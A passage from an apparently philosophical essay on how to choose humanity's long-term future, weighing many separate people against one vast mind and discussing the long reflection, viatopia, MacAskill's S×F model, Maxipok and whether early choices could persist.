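Bostrom's gradual exploration of the posthuman realm fits better with the need to turn back, and it might teach us something about k well before anyone built a planet-sized mind. A mind of 100 brain-equivalents would have a welfare of 1 if k is 0, 10 if k is 0.5, 100 if k is 1 and about 316 if k is 1.25. If a woman who had grown to that size remembered her human life well, she could compare it with her new one. Her report would have all the problems of testimony from enlarged minds. The mind in B would also still be fourteen orders of magnitude larger than hers, and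 k might change over that range.

Small steps can also become hard to refuse. If people who enlarge their minds gain an advantage at work, others may feel they have to follow, and society may be unable to reverse a step that any one person could. Bostrom treats global security and wide access to the technology as conditions for exploring well, and meeting them would ease some of that pressure.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord recommends that humanity first bring the risk of permanent catastrophe down to a low level, then spend as long as it needs working out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue that future. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. If the future lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up 0.001% of it, and even a slight improvement in the final choice would make up for the delay. The main losers would be people who died during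 the reflection and might have had better lives if humanity had acted sooner.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses "viatopia" for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible version. He thinks viatopia would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, many futures still open and careful ways of making major decisions. We can aim for these things without knowing whether we should end up with A or B. Carlsmith similarly advises people today to protect humanity's chance of a very good future and leave its design to those who understand more.

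Carlsmith imagines millions of digital minds that spend a thousand years trying to understand everything. Each runs on enough computers to fill a fifty-floor building. He distinguishes two ways of deferring to them. We defer concretely if we expect them to answer our questions, and sublimely if we expect them to think in ways we can't, with concepts we don't have. He recommends some of both. He points out that people in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected exorcism, but we have mostly stopped asking about it.

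Someone who defers concretely expects the digital minds to discover the value of k, while someone who defers sublimely thinks they may find the question "How does welfare grow with brain size?" as misguided as we find questions about the best way to drive out demons. That possibility is a reason not to build a future that would be good only if our present theory of welfare were right. But if everything we now think might be replaced, we would have no grounds for trying to prevent anything. We therefore need to trust some of our ideas, and among the safest is the idea that a mind in lasting agony has a bad life.

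### Who the later judges will be

Deferring to later minds is less neutral than it sounds, because choices made now affect what those minds are like. The first enlarged people may admire B if they are chosen for their love of solitude and order, or A if they are chosen for their sociability. Both groups might reason without error from the values they began with.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why agreement among people today doesn't show that their views would converge on reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in slightly different directions will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they will be far apart. People with advanced technology could diverge much more than people do now, by changing their own minds in different ways and consulting differently trained AI advisers. Much present agreement is also about things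 like health, which serve many purposes, so people with different theories of welfare can all favour them.

The movement of past values towards ours is also less reassuring than it seems, because we would see such a movement whatever our values were. And much of the progress people admire came about because mistreated groups protested, which minds designed never to complain and people who don't yet exist can't do.

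This objection doesn't rule out the long reflection, since someone has to judge, and better-informed judges are usually preferable. But the choice of judges partly determines the outcome. The best protection is probably to vary the route the judges take, as with the copies of the bus driver, and to include judges who started with different values.

### Why survival might not be enough

Even if people survive long enough to choose, they may choose badly. MacAskill makes this point with a simple model:

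expected value = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the average value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve. In his example, S is 80% and F is 10%, which are close to his own views. Removing all the risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

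The ratio is sensitive to the inputs. With an S of 99% and an F of 1%, it is almost 10,000. It also compares the value of completely solving each problem, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that improving the distant future may be so much harder than preventing disasters that the larger problem isn't the better one to work on.

F could be low because a single serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by multiplying several factors together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only about 0.034. The mind in B might score well for happiness but close to zero for diversity, and on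 this model the low diversity score would bring its total value close to zero. But it is disputed whether the factors multiply, as it was in the discussion of fragile value.

Bostrom has suggested a rule called Maxipok: when trying to do impartial good, maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought replies that this works only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. To show how else an action x can matter, the essay splits its effect into two parts:

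(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if we do, and the subscript b marks their values if we do nothing. In one example, governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later period 5% worse. If K_b is 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 to the expected value of the future and the worse periods subtract 0.05. The world government therefore does more harm than good, but under maxipok, the rule of maximizing P, governments should still form it.

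The same essay argues that futures are unlikely to fall into two clear groups because people may divide resources between different ways of life. A civilisation could likewise choose a mix of A and B. If half the hardware went to a single mind and half to separate people, the result would have at least 42% of the value of the better pure option under each of our evaluator's four hypotheses. Choosing only A would yield a ten-thousandth of the available value if k is 1.25, and choosing only B would yield almost none if k is 0.

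As he studied these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of F from below 1% to near 10%, and Forethought now gives 5–10%. Estimates that change this much are rough guides at best. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as empty. It might contain far more joy and discovery than all of history so far.

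Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. A commenter in the thread thought that aiming for the island was the wrong approach. If the ship will probably miss it, the commenter suggested, it would be better to improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards better futures and settles on a very good one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who already has a particular future in mind, but it applies less to viatopia, which is largely about making society able to steer well.

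### Whether early choices last

All this would matter less for a billion-year-old civilisation if the effects of today's choices faded. Most laws and empires have disappeared within a few centuries, which is a reason to expect the same of whatever we set up. But Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that technology could end this pattern, with history settling into one lasting state after a period of unpredictable change.

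Rulers have usually lost control because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or rivals and new inventions overtook them. Future rulers might live indefinitely or make copies of themselves. They could design the next generation to share their values, so they wouldn't need to oppress anyone into agreement. They could also have an advanced AI enforce a constitution, keep copies of the AI in many places, and bring back the original to check that its successors hadn't drifted. If star systems are hard to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them.

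A ruling group might secure a billion years of power in stages, first securing ten years, then using them to secure twenty more, then forty, and so on. Twenty-seven such periods would take it past a billion years. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each one, it would have a 76% chance of getting through them all. At 90%, the chance would be only 6%. So the argument depends on rulers becoming extremely secure, and no past government has come close to that.

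MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from anything. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that the effects of our actions could persist for millions of years. Moorhouse isn't confident that they could, but he thinks it plausible enough to affect what people should work on. He adds that many of the same choices could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

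If early choices might last, it makes sense to prefer those that leave later people free to change course. Forethought suggests, for example, that major treaties should expire unless people renew them, and that nobody should claim resources beyond Earth too early. These measures have drawbacks, since good rules can expire as well as bad ones.

A would also be easier to leave than B. If the people in A learned that k was well above 1, those who wanted to could merge into larger minds, a few at a time, and stop if it went badly. If the mind in B learned that k was 0, it could in principle divide itself into 10^16 people, but only if its single set of aims allowed it to, and there would be nobody else to persuade it.
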